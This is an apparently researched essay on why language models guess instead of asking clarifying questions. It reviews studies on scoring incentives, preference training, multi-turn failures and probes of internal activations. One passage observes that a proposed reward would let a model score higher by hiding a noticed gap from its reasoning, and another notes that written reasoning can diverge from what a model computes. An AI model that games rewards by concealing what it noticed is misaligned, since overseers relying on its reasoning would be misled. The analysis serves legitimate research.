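Suppose a rater compares two replies to the headache message. One explains tension-type headache and suggests paracetamol and rest. The other only asks how quickly the pain came on. The question is useful only once the woman has replied and the chatbot has changed its advice, but the rater chooses before either happens.

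In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that this leads raters to prefer complete answers based on a guess about what the user meant. They present this as speculation and didn't study raters' choices. The review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers and that reward models inherit this bias. But a clarifying question can also be fluent, so a preference for fluency wouldn't necessarily discourage questions.

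### What a guess is worth

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine mark each answer simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A request for clarification also earns nothing under this kind of marking. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

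p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining always scores zero, so guessing pays even when p is only 1%. Now suppose that a wrong answer loses k points. The expected score becomes

p − (1 − p) × k

which is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the break-even confidence to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

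Kalai and colleagues recommend first choosing the break-even confidence t, then setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t) and stating the rule in the question. They list a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but their formula gives 3.

A penalty discourages guessing but doesn't reward questions. In the earlier invented vignette with the onset removed, the model gave tension-type headache a probability of 51%, migraine 30%, haemorrhage 17% and sinusitis 2%. Suppose again that 90% of haemorrhages and 10% of the other conditions begin suddenly. If the model asks about onset and the answer is "suddenly", haemorrhage becomes the most likely diagnosis at 65%. If the answer is "gradually", tension-type headache leads at 60%. Across both replies, the model's best guess is right 61% of the time on average.

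| Expected score | Right or wrong, first reply only | Wrong answer costs 3 points, first reply only | Right or wrong, after the patient's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names tension-type headache | 0.51 | −0.96 | 0.51 |
| Says it can't tell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks how quickly the pain came on | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

A penalty for wrong answers makes "I can't tell" score higher than guessing, but asking a question scores no higher than giving up. A question scores higher only when the scoring includes what happens after it is asked. Penalties alone might therefore produce a model like MedGemma-27B, which never gave an answer in half of its staged cases.

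Kalai and colleagues prove that a test-taker should never abstain under right-or-wrong marking, but they don't test whether training models under different marking rules changes their behaviour. Their definition of an error also excludes mistakes that depend on something the user left out. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. The headache message also leaves something out, so their theory supports the general argument about guessing but doesn't directly cover her case.

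Med42-70B answered almost every staged case before seeing any facts. Right-or-wrong marking would encourage this behavior, but that doesn't show where the model learned it. HealthBench, unlike an exam marked right or wrong, also gives some credit for asking questions.

### Questions before and after preference training

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models at different stages of training. They used written conversations between people, including some in which one person gave another emotional support. They stopped each conversation before one person's turn, such as the supporter's, and had a model write that turn instead. GPT-4 then classified the human's and the model's versions, using categories such as follow-up questions, which ask for more information, and clarifications, which check what the other person meant.

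| Share of turns in emotional-support conversations | Follow-up questions | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 29.4% | 0.1% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B after preference training | 16.0% | 0.9% |

These models are now old, but later studies could repeat the experiment behind the two Mistral rows. Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on example conversations, then gave it preference training, saving ten versions during each stage. For each version, they measured how closely the places where it asked questions agreed with the places where human supporters had asked them. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on this agreement. During preference training, agreement fell as training went on, with a correlation between agreement and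 training time of −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifying questions.

The frequency of questions changed less clearly. Follow-ups fell by a fifth, but the confidence intervals overlap, and clarifications became slightly more common. The fine-tuned model already asked 8 points fewer follow-ups than the human supporters, and preference training widened that gap by only 4 more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preference training affected when the model asked questions than that it made the model stop asking them.

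GPT-3.5 Instruct asked follow-up questions about as often as people did, and nearly three times as often as ChatGPT 3.5. Shaikh and colleagues say Instruct was trained with an older procedure. The difference fits the idea that later training suppressed questions, but OpenAI's models are closed, so the comparison is uncontrolled.

The training data also support this explanation. In the preference data for Mistral, 13.77% of the chosen replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. These preferences were synthetic, so they aren't evidence of what human raters like. Some replies with questions may also have been rejected because they were worse in other ways. The assistant asked a question in only 11.83% of the fine-tuning examples.

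To check this with human feedback, Shaikh and colleagues examined Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained. Questions and acknowledgements (such as "I see") together became 7.0% less common after one kind of preference training and 12.1% after another. These figures don't measure the change in questions alone.

Finally, the researchers told ChatGPT 3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary and to use follow-ups. Its follow-up rate rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate. The kappa for its agreement with the human supporters on when to ask a follow-up rose from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two people. For clarifications, agreement was slightly worse than chance. The model could produce questions when told to, but the instruction didn't enable it to identify when they were needed.

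### Rewarding what happens after the question

If raters undervalue questions because they can't see the result, a reward based on the next turns should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on short factual questions from web searches, many of them ambiguous. A question about football, for example, could refer to different sports. They trained three small open models to write clarifying questions, then labelled pairs of those questions in two ways:

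- An existing reward model, trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, chose the question it scored higher.
- A program simulated the replies of users with different meanings in mind, let the model answer each one, and chose the question that led to more right answers.

They trained each model separately on each set of labels. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how well the final answers matched what users expected.

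| Answer score | Before preference training | Single-reply reward | Reward from later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma (7B) | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The comparison is well controlled because the candidate questions were the same and only the labels differed. Rewarding later turns improved the answers by 4 to 6 points more than the single-reply reward did. However, these models always asked a question, so the experiment shows that the reward affected the quality of their questions, but not whether it affected how often they asked.

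Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that could either ask or answer, and each version's average number of turns shows how often it asked. After training with rewards from later turns, Llama 2 asked in 56% of cases instead of 12%, Llama 3 in 57% instead of 40%, and Gemma in 61% instead of 43%. When a direct answer and a question did equally well, the labels favoured the direct answer, so the training didn't reward questions for their own sake.

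The training explanation predicts those increases, but they were measured by comparing each model before and after extra training. Zhang and colleagues didn't also train a copy of each model with the single-reply reward, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from looking ahead and how much would have come from any further training on pairs of questions and answers.

Asking more often also did little to improve the timing of the questions. Llama 2's choices agreed with human judgements of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. It was better at recognising when a direct answer would work, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% for random choices. The model hadn't learned to recognise ambiguity as people do, though some of its questions may have helped with queries that people considered clear.

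### Base models and a cleaner test

If preference training causes the habit, a model without it should ask more questions. Neither study settles this. Shaikh and colleagues list no untuned base model for comparison. Zhang and colleagues started from base models, but they report how often the models asked questions only for versions fine-tuned on a mixture of questions and direct answers.

A base model is also hard to test fairly. Given the woman's message, it might continue her story or write another patient's post instead of replying. A researcher could put a few sample consultations in the prompt, but the number of questions in those samples would influence how many the model produced.

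A cleaner test would start with one fine-tuned model and many incomplete patient messages, each paired with a possible answer and a possible question. Researchers would train one copy of the model on judgements of the first reply and another on judgements made after the patient had responded, keeping the messages, the amount of training and everything else the same. Both copies would then choose whether to ask or answer on new messages, some of which already contained enough facts to answer.

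If rewarding single replies is the cause, the copy trained that way should ask fewer questions than the other copy when an important fact is missing. It wouldn't be enough for the other copy to ask more questions overall, because it might ask just as often when nothing is missing.

Preference training could make a model both more willing to answer and too sure of its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which base models were often well calibrated on various tasks but lost that calibration after preference training. An experiment that changed the reward would therefore need to measure both effects.

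### Getting lost after an early answer

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of early answers in tasks outside medicine. In one of their problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. In one condition, the model receives the whole problem at once. In another, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready, then supplies the other facts over several turns.

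A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will give three hours. Once it receives the rate of 8 snowballs an hour, it should change its answer to five hours. If it keeps working from its first answer, it may still be wrong after receiving every fact.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The six tasks included writing code, querying databases, solving maths problems and summarising documents. The simulated user revealed at most one new piece of information per turn, and nobody told the models that anything was missing. Each conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no more information to reveal.

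Performance fell by an average of 39% in relative terms compared with when the models received the original instruction in one message, so a model that scored 90 would drop to about 55. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were no better than the rest at avoiding this drop. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also did worse when the information came in only two parts.

Another comparison helps separate missing facts from the effects of the earlier conversation.

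| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Pieces spread over several turns, then all restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the second and fourth rows, the last message contains every piece, yet the models scored 14 to 18 points lower when a conversation came before it. Their own premature answers in that conversation may have caused some of the drop, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those answers from the effects of the conversation's length or other contents.

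Models appear to build on their old answers. Correct programs they wrote over several turns were 27% longer on average than correct programs they wrote from a single message. Laban and colleagues suggest that the models kept assumptions from earlier attempts when they should have discarded them.

For code and maths, the researchers also compared scores by how early in the conversation the model gave its first answer. The average score was 30.9 when that answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models usually answered on the first turn, so the timing varied too little to compare.

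This large difference is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that waiting improves scores. Harder problems could have led to both early attempts and low scores. The stopping rule may also have exaggerated the difference. If the researchers measured time as a share of the turns that took place, a correct first answer would always count as late because it ended the conversation, and every early first answer would be wrong. A fairer test would randomly assign the same model to answer early or wait, then compare the scores.

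Laban and colleagues didn't vary the models' training, so their experiment shows the harm of answering early more clearly than it shows why models do it. The models also received the remaining facts whether or not they asked for them, as in MINT.

### A misunderstanding of what the user wants

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reinterpret these failures in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that a provisional answer is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasion. They attribute the failures mainly to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. For example, a model may treat a user's next fragment of information as approval of its earlier guess.

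Their remedy is a second model, called a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the original model to answer. They guide the mediator with general rules drawn from a few earlier conversations that failed. They tested this on four of Laban and colleagues' tasks.

| Average score | Full instruction | Spread over several turns | Rewritten by the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
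| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper lists 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but the model's scores on the four tasks average 91.1. The mediator recovered well over half of each model's loss. A memory tool that retrieved earlier details raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, which suggests that forgetting what the user had said wasn't the model's main problem.

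Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because a user's words may not be enough to show what they mean. That is true early in a conversation. By the end of these tests, however, the user had supplied every necessary fact, and the mediator improved the result without asking for more. Better training might therefore teach a model to do the mediator's rewriting itself.

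Their case against scaling also relies on a misreading of the earlier results. They say performance fell by a nearly constant 60% across models, but in Laban and colleagues' table, the models kept about 60% of their performance.

The mediator's success doesn't rule out damage from early answers, because the mediator also removes those answers. One of its generated rules is to collect details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The original model then starts again from a clean request. The mediator could help by interpreting the user's messages better, by removing the old answers, or in both ways.

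The disagreement matters less for the headache message, where the woman clearly wants to know what could be causing the pain. If she hasn't said how it began, a mediator can't include that in the rewritten request. It would have to ask her, which Liu and colleagues' system doesn't do. They prefer to leave the model's tendency to answer in place, on the grounds that users typically expect an immediate reply.

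### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's published policy for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, tells them to ask clarifying questions in some cases rather than answer every incomplete message as it stands. An early version included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A later version changed this to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

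In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) also tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions as appropriate. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. That passage is about misunderstanding a task, whereas the chatbot in the headache example understands the task but lacks a fact about the patient.

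The words "when appropriate" leave the hardest decision to the model. A chatbot could follow the guideline by asking the woman how her pain began, or by saying that its advice assumes a gradual onset. The second reply would at least tell her that the onset matters. A rater comparing first replies might prefer it to the question alone, because it gives her some advice straight away.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. It describes a goal, and a model trained towards it may still fall short. If reward models or benchmarks favour complete answers, they could lead the model to depart from the written policy. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than older models to ask for context it needed. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, but OpenAI didn't isolate the change that caused the improvement.

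Models seem to rarely state their assumptions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 answers that several models gave to questions with necessary context missing. Only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the gap before answering, and 52.0% were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 27.3% contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample excludes replies that asked for clarification, so it doesn't show how often models asked. It does suggest that when models answered, they seldom told the user they had filled in a missing fact.

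## Whether models represent what they have not been told

A reply that fills a gap without mentioning it doesn't show whether anything inside the model registered the gap. The claim that models "cannot represent what they do not know" could mean three different things about the woman's headache message:

- There is no signal. Nothing in the model's computation distinguishes a message that omits a necessary fact from one that includes it.
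- There is an unused signal. Something inside the model registers the gap, but has too little effect on the reply.
- There is a vague signal. The model registers that something is missing, but not that the missing fact is how the headache began.

If the model has no signal that information is missing, the service has to supply a list of facts to check. If the model has a signal but doesn't use it, training or a better prompt might be enough to change that. If the signal is vague, making the model act on it would produce more questions, but they might be about stress and screen time rather than the facts the diagnosis depends on.

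### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. To look for a signal in them, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. They record the activations for many answerable and unanswerable questions, then find the weights that best separate the two groups:

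score = weight 1 × activation 1 + weight 2 × activation 2 + … + constant

probability that the question is unanswerable = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Real probes use thousands of activations, but suppose one uses only two, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The score is 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%.

A more powerful classifier could learn to solve the task itself, so its success would be weak evidence of what the model represents. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses probes for another purpose, keeps them simple for this reason. It also tests each probe only on questions left out of that probe's training.

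A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but that information may not be about missing facts. If researchers make problems unanswerable by deleting a sentence, for example, those problems are shorter, and a probe could succeed by detecting length. A failed probe doesn't prove that the signal is absent, since a weighted sum may be too simple to find it. Even a real signal may have no effect on the reply. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the activations, which is called steering, and see whether the reply changes.

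### Signals in unanswerable problems

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes on five open reasoning models to distinguish answerable maths problems from unanswerable ones, using 2,000 pairs with one of each. Each probe averaged its predictions over everything the model had written so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models.

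That rise makes the result harder to interpret, because by the end the model may have written that the problem lacks information, and the probe could be detecting those words. High accuracy before the model had written anything would be better evidence of a signal separate from the model's words. Some problems were unanswerable because they contained unrealistic conditions or had no question, so the probe may also partly detect oddness.

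A probe that had learned only the quirks of one dataset should fail on another. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* with six datasets and six open models. Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing information and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.77–0.97, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.77–0.90 when probes were trained and tested on different sets of questions about a written passage.

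*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports the only experiment that altered the signal itself. It computes a direction in activation space by subtracting the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. As a classifier, this direction transferred to new datasets better than the strongest alternative, though the alternative was slightly more accurate on its training dataset. Pushing a model's activations along the direction made the model abstain.

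This is evidence that the signal can affect behaviour. However, the researchers chose the direction partly by how well steering along it worked, so we would expect some effect. Making a model abstain is also easier than making it abstain at the right time, because strong enough steering might make it refuse even complete questions.

Together, these studies count heavily against the claim that there is no signal, at least for maths problems and questions about a passage.

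### Putting the signal to use

If the model has the signal but doesn't use it, a program that reads the signal and intervenes should help. Liu and colleagues ran their probe while the model was reasoning. When the predicted probability crossed a threshold, the program added a warning that the question might lack information and an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model's reasoning depended on anything missing. For comparison, they triggered the same intervention when the model gave "I don't know" as an interim answer.

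| Abstained on unanswerable maths problems | No intervention | Triggered by interim answer | Triggered by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 53.1% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 41.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 67.3% | 75.3% |

Using the probe changed accuracy on answerable problems by less than 3 points. The probe also worked better than the interim answers, so the activations seem to have held information that the model didn't use in its answers.

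But much of the increase in abstention came from the instruction. Without it, the first model's abstention rate rose only to 26.1%, even though the program still cut the reasoning short. The instruction also gave the model the conclusion it should have reached itself. Originally, the first model ran out of space without reaching a conclusion in 55.3% of the unanswerable problems and made up an answer in 27.8%, so many of its failures weren't premature answers.

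Detecting missing information helped less in conversation. Kamiński and colleagues labelled 1,661 points in 423 conversations and added a simulated user who answered clarifying questions. They used a probe to decide when information was missing. The system's final success was within 0.08 of what it achieved with the correct labels, so a better probe could have added little. Yet the system didn't reliably beat the models' ordinary replies. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining shortfall to how models used the clarifications.

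This is consistent with a result from the guessing game in MT-InfoSeek. When Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished set of questions and answers, the stronger models identified the hidden object more reliably. A chatbot could likewise ask about the onset, learn that it was sudden, and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Mentioning a gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models sometimes write that a fact is missing and then answer as if they had it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. A language model judged whether each response pointed out the missing information and whether it ended by abstaining. The questions covered maths, history, science and MediQ's medical cases, and the figures below combine all of them.

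| Share of incomplete questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14B) | Qwen3-Thinking (30B) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't mention the gap or abstain | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Mentioned the gap but didn't abstain | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Mentioned the gap and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |

The models acted on only about 40% of the gaps they mentioned, which again suggests that they have a signal they don't use. But in most of the failures (60–67%, first row), the response never mentioned a gap. In these cases, the model may have had no signal, or one that didn't reach its written reasoning.

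Gu and colleagues then added a prompt telling the models to check for missing information before solving the problem. When they mentioned a gap, both models now abstained over 90% of the time, up from about 40%. The share of gaps they mentioned rose less, from 45.3% to 56.5% for DeepSeek and from 52.9% to 72.8% for Qwen. It therefore seems easier to make a model act on a gap it has mentioned than to make it find the gap.

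They also trained the models to write a verdict on whether the question was answerable, and to stop if it wasn't. Afterwards, the models abstained over 99% of the time when they mentioned a gap, but the required format nearly guarantees this. DeepSeek now found 88.7% of the gaps, while Qwen found 72.9%, almost the same as with the prompt. The training also lowered accuracy on complete questions by about 4 to 5 points.

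### A reward for stopping at the gap

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, looked for the first mention of missing information in each model's reasoning. They split the reasoning at punctuation marks and had a language model judge whether each piece mentioned that information was missing. On unanswerable questions, the first mention came within about the first quarter of the reasoning, and the models then kept reasoning. Unlike Gu and colleagues, the researchers didn't count how often the models went on to answer anyway.

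The judge's errors could make the gap seem to appear earlier than it did. On more than 700 sentences labelled by one of the researchers, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of sentence) was 87%. If it was equally accurate on both kinds, it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary sentences, and its first false alarm would come at about the eighth ordinary sentence on average.

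Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, using a reward that penalises reasoning after the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × outcome − 0.5 × share of the reasoning that comes after the first mention of a gap

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, and 0 otherwise. Reasoning that never mentions a gap incurs no penalty. Four hypothetical responses to an incomplete problem would score as follows.

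| Response to an incomplete problem | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops after sentence 12, abstains | 0.917 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40, abstains | 0.625 |
| Never mentions the gap, answers | 0.500 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40, answers | 0.125 |

A model scores highest by stopping promptly to abstain, as intended. But if it answers anyway, it scores better by not mentioning the missing information in its reasoning. Such omission doesn't seem to have been the main effect. The first mention of the missing information stayed in about the same place in the smaller models and moved earlier in the largest.

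Correct abstention rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's results section, though its abstract gives 14.7%. Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points.

The efficiency part of the reward may not explain the better abstention, despite the paper's title, because a simpler reward based only on the outcome also improved abstention. On incomplete maths problems, the new reward clearly beat the simpler one for only one of the four models. On most kinds of question in AbstentionBench, a broader test, the three smaller models abstained correctly 69% of the time before training, 77% with the new reward and 85% with the simpler one. However, the simpler reward reduced accuracy on answerable questions slightly more.

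If rewarding outcomes alone makes a model abstain, the model may already have had a signal for when to abstain but not used it, although the training could also have created one. A comparison between versions of the same models suggests that earlier training suppressed abstention. Versions trained to follow instructions were better at abstaining than at answering, while versions trained to reason at length were worse.

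Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried Liu and colleagues' probe method on one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They had already instructed the model in their prompt to abstain as soon as it found that information was missing. The probe barely changed the rate of correct abstention (79.4% without it and 79.2% with it), and the model wrongly abstained on a third of answerable questions. A probe may add little when the prompt already instructs the model to look for missing information.

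### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its computation. The activations behind each token contain far more information than the token itself, so they can represent that something is missing even when the text doesn't mention it. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which the probe outperformed the interim answers.

Conversely, a model may imitate remarks about missing details from similar solutions in its training data, even if the remark has no effect on its answer. Researchers could test this by deleting the remark, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether its answer changes. Training that rewards or penalises particular sentences makes the problem worse, because it can change what a model writes without changing what it computes.

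The way researchers ask for an explanation can also make a model seem to have recognised more than it had. Liu and colleagues interrupted models during failed attempts and asked them to explain why the question was unanswerable. Many of the explanations were correct, but by asking this, the researchers had already told the models that the question couldn't be answered.

### Something missing, but not what

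Probes that separate answerable from unanswerable questions don't show whether a model represents which fact is missing or only that something is missing. The best evidence for the vaguer representation is behavioural. Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that even when models detect a gap, they often can't identify the missing fact.

Huang and colleagues also analysed what models wrote before asking their first question in the logic puzzles. Models were more likely to end up with enough facts if more of the facts they considered asking about were relevant, even after allowing for reasoning length and problem difficulty. The relevance of those facts also predicted whether a model would recover from a poor first question. General statements that information was missing predicted almost nothing.

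If the same is true in medicine, a chatbot that writes "I don't have enough information to be sure" is no more likely to ask when the symptoms began than one that doesn't. This analysis relies on written reasoning, with its usual weaknesses, and shows a correlation, not a cause.

### When a missing test is evidence

A gap in a hospital record can carry information, which statisticians call informative missingness. For example, doctors usually measure the gases in arterial blood only when a patient has serious trouble breathing, so the absence of this test suggests that nobody was worried about the patient's breathing.

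*Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) tested whether language models use missing laboratory results as clues. The researchers gave Qwen3 models the laboratory results from the first 48 hours for 500 patients admitted to a coronary care unit as emergencies, and asked the models to estimate each patient's chance of dying in hospital. An ordinary statistical model predicted deaths better when it also knew which tests were missing, so the gaps contained useful information.

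The researchers compared four prompts. The first left out tests that hadn't been done, and the second listed them as "Not measured". The third also told the model to work out what the missing tests might mean. The fourth explained the meaning, for example that doctors may omit a test because the patient is stable.

They scored the estimates by log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Lower scores are better. Giving the true outcome a 90% chance scores 0.11, and giving it 10% scores 2.30. A model that gave everyone 50% would score 0.69.

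| Log-loss | Missing tests left out | Listed as "Not measured" | Told to infer the meaning | Told the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |

Listing the missing tests changed the estimates for individual patients but made little difference on average. So the models responded to the gaps without drawing sensible conclusions from them, which is closest to having a vague signal that something is missing. Asking the models to infer what the gaps meant helped the smallest model but made the two largest worse, and only the full explanation helped all four.

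Even that improvement may not show that the models had learned to use missing tests as evidence. Telling them that missing tests suggest a stable patient could lower their risk estimates for nearly everyone. If the models had been predicting too many deaths, this alone would improve their scores.

The same instruction would be dangerous in a chat with a patient. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that gaps in what a patient types reflect the patient's medical knowledge or behaviour, not a clinical decision. A chatbot that took the woman's silence about the onset as reassurance would judge a haemorrhage less likely when it should be asking questions to check for one.

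### From maths problems to patients

Only Kobayashi and colleagues' study is wholly medical, and it concerns hospital records. Gu and colleagues included medical cases among other questions. The probe and steering results come from maths problems and general reading questions. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so these experiments used open models and don't show what happens inside GPT-5 or Claude.

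The results are evidence that a language model can represent missing information, but not that it does so for a patient's message. A sum with a missing number has no answer, whereas the headache message has a plausible one that may be correct, so a signal that a problem can't be solved might not appear. A signal that responded to any omission would appear in every consultation, because every patient leaves something out. A useful signal would have to respond only to omissions that could change the advice.

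To test whether a model represents a missing fact, researchers could write many headache messages in three versions of similar length, with a sudden onset, a gradual onset or no mention of onset. They would train a probe to recognise the third version, then test it on new wordings, including messages that omit something unimportant instead. If the probe worked, they could strengthen the signal it detects and see whether the model asked how the pain began. If it did, the signal had been specific enough to guide a question, but the model had not been using it. If the model only hedged more, the signal was probably too vague.
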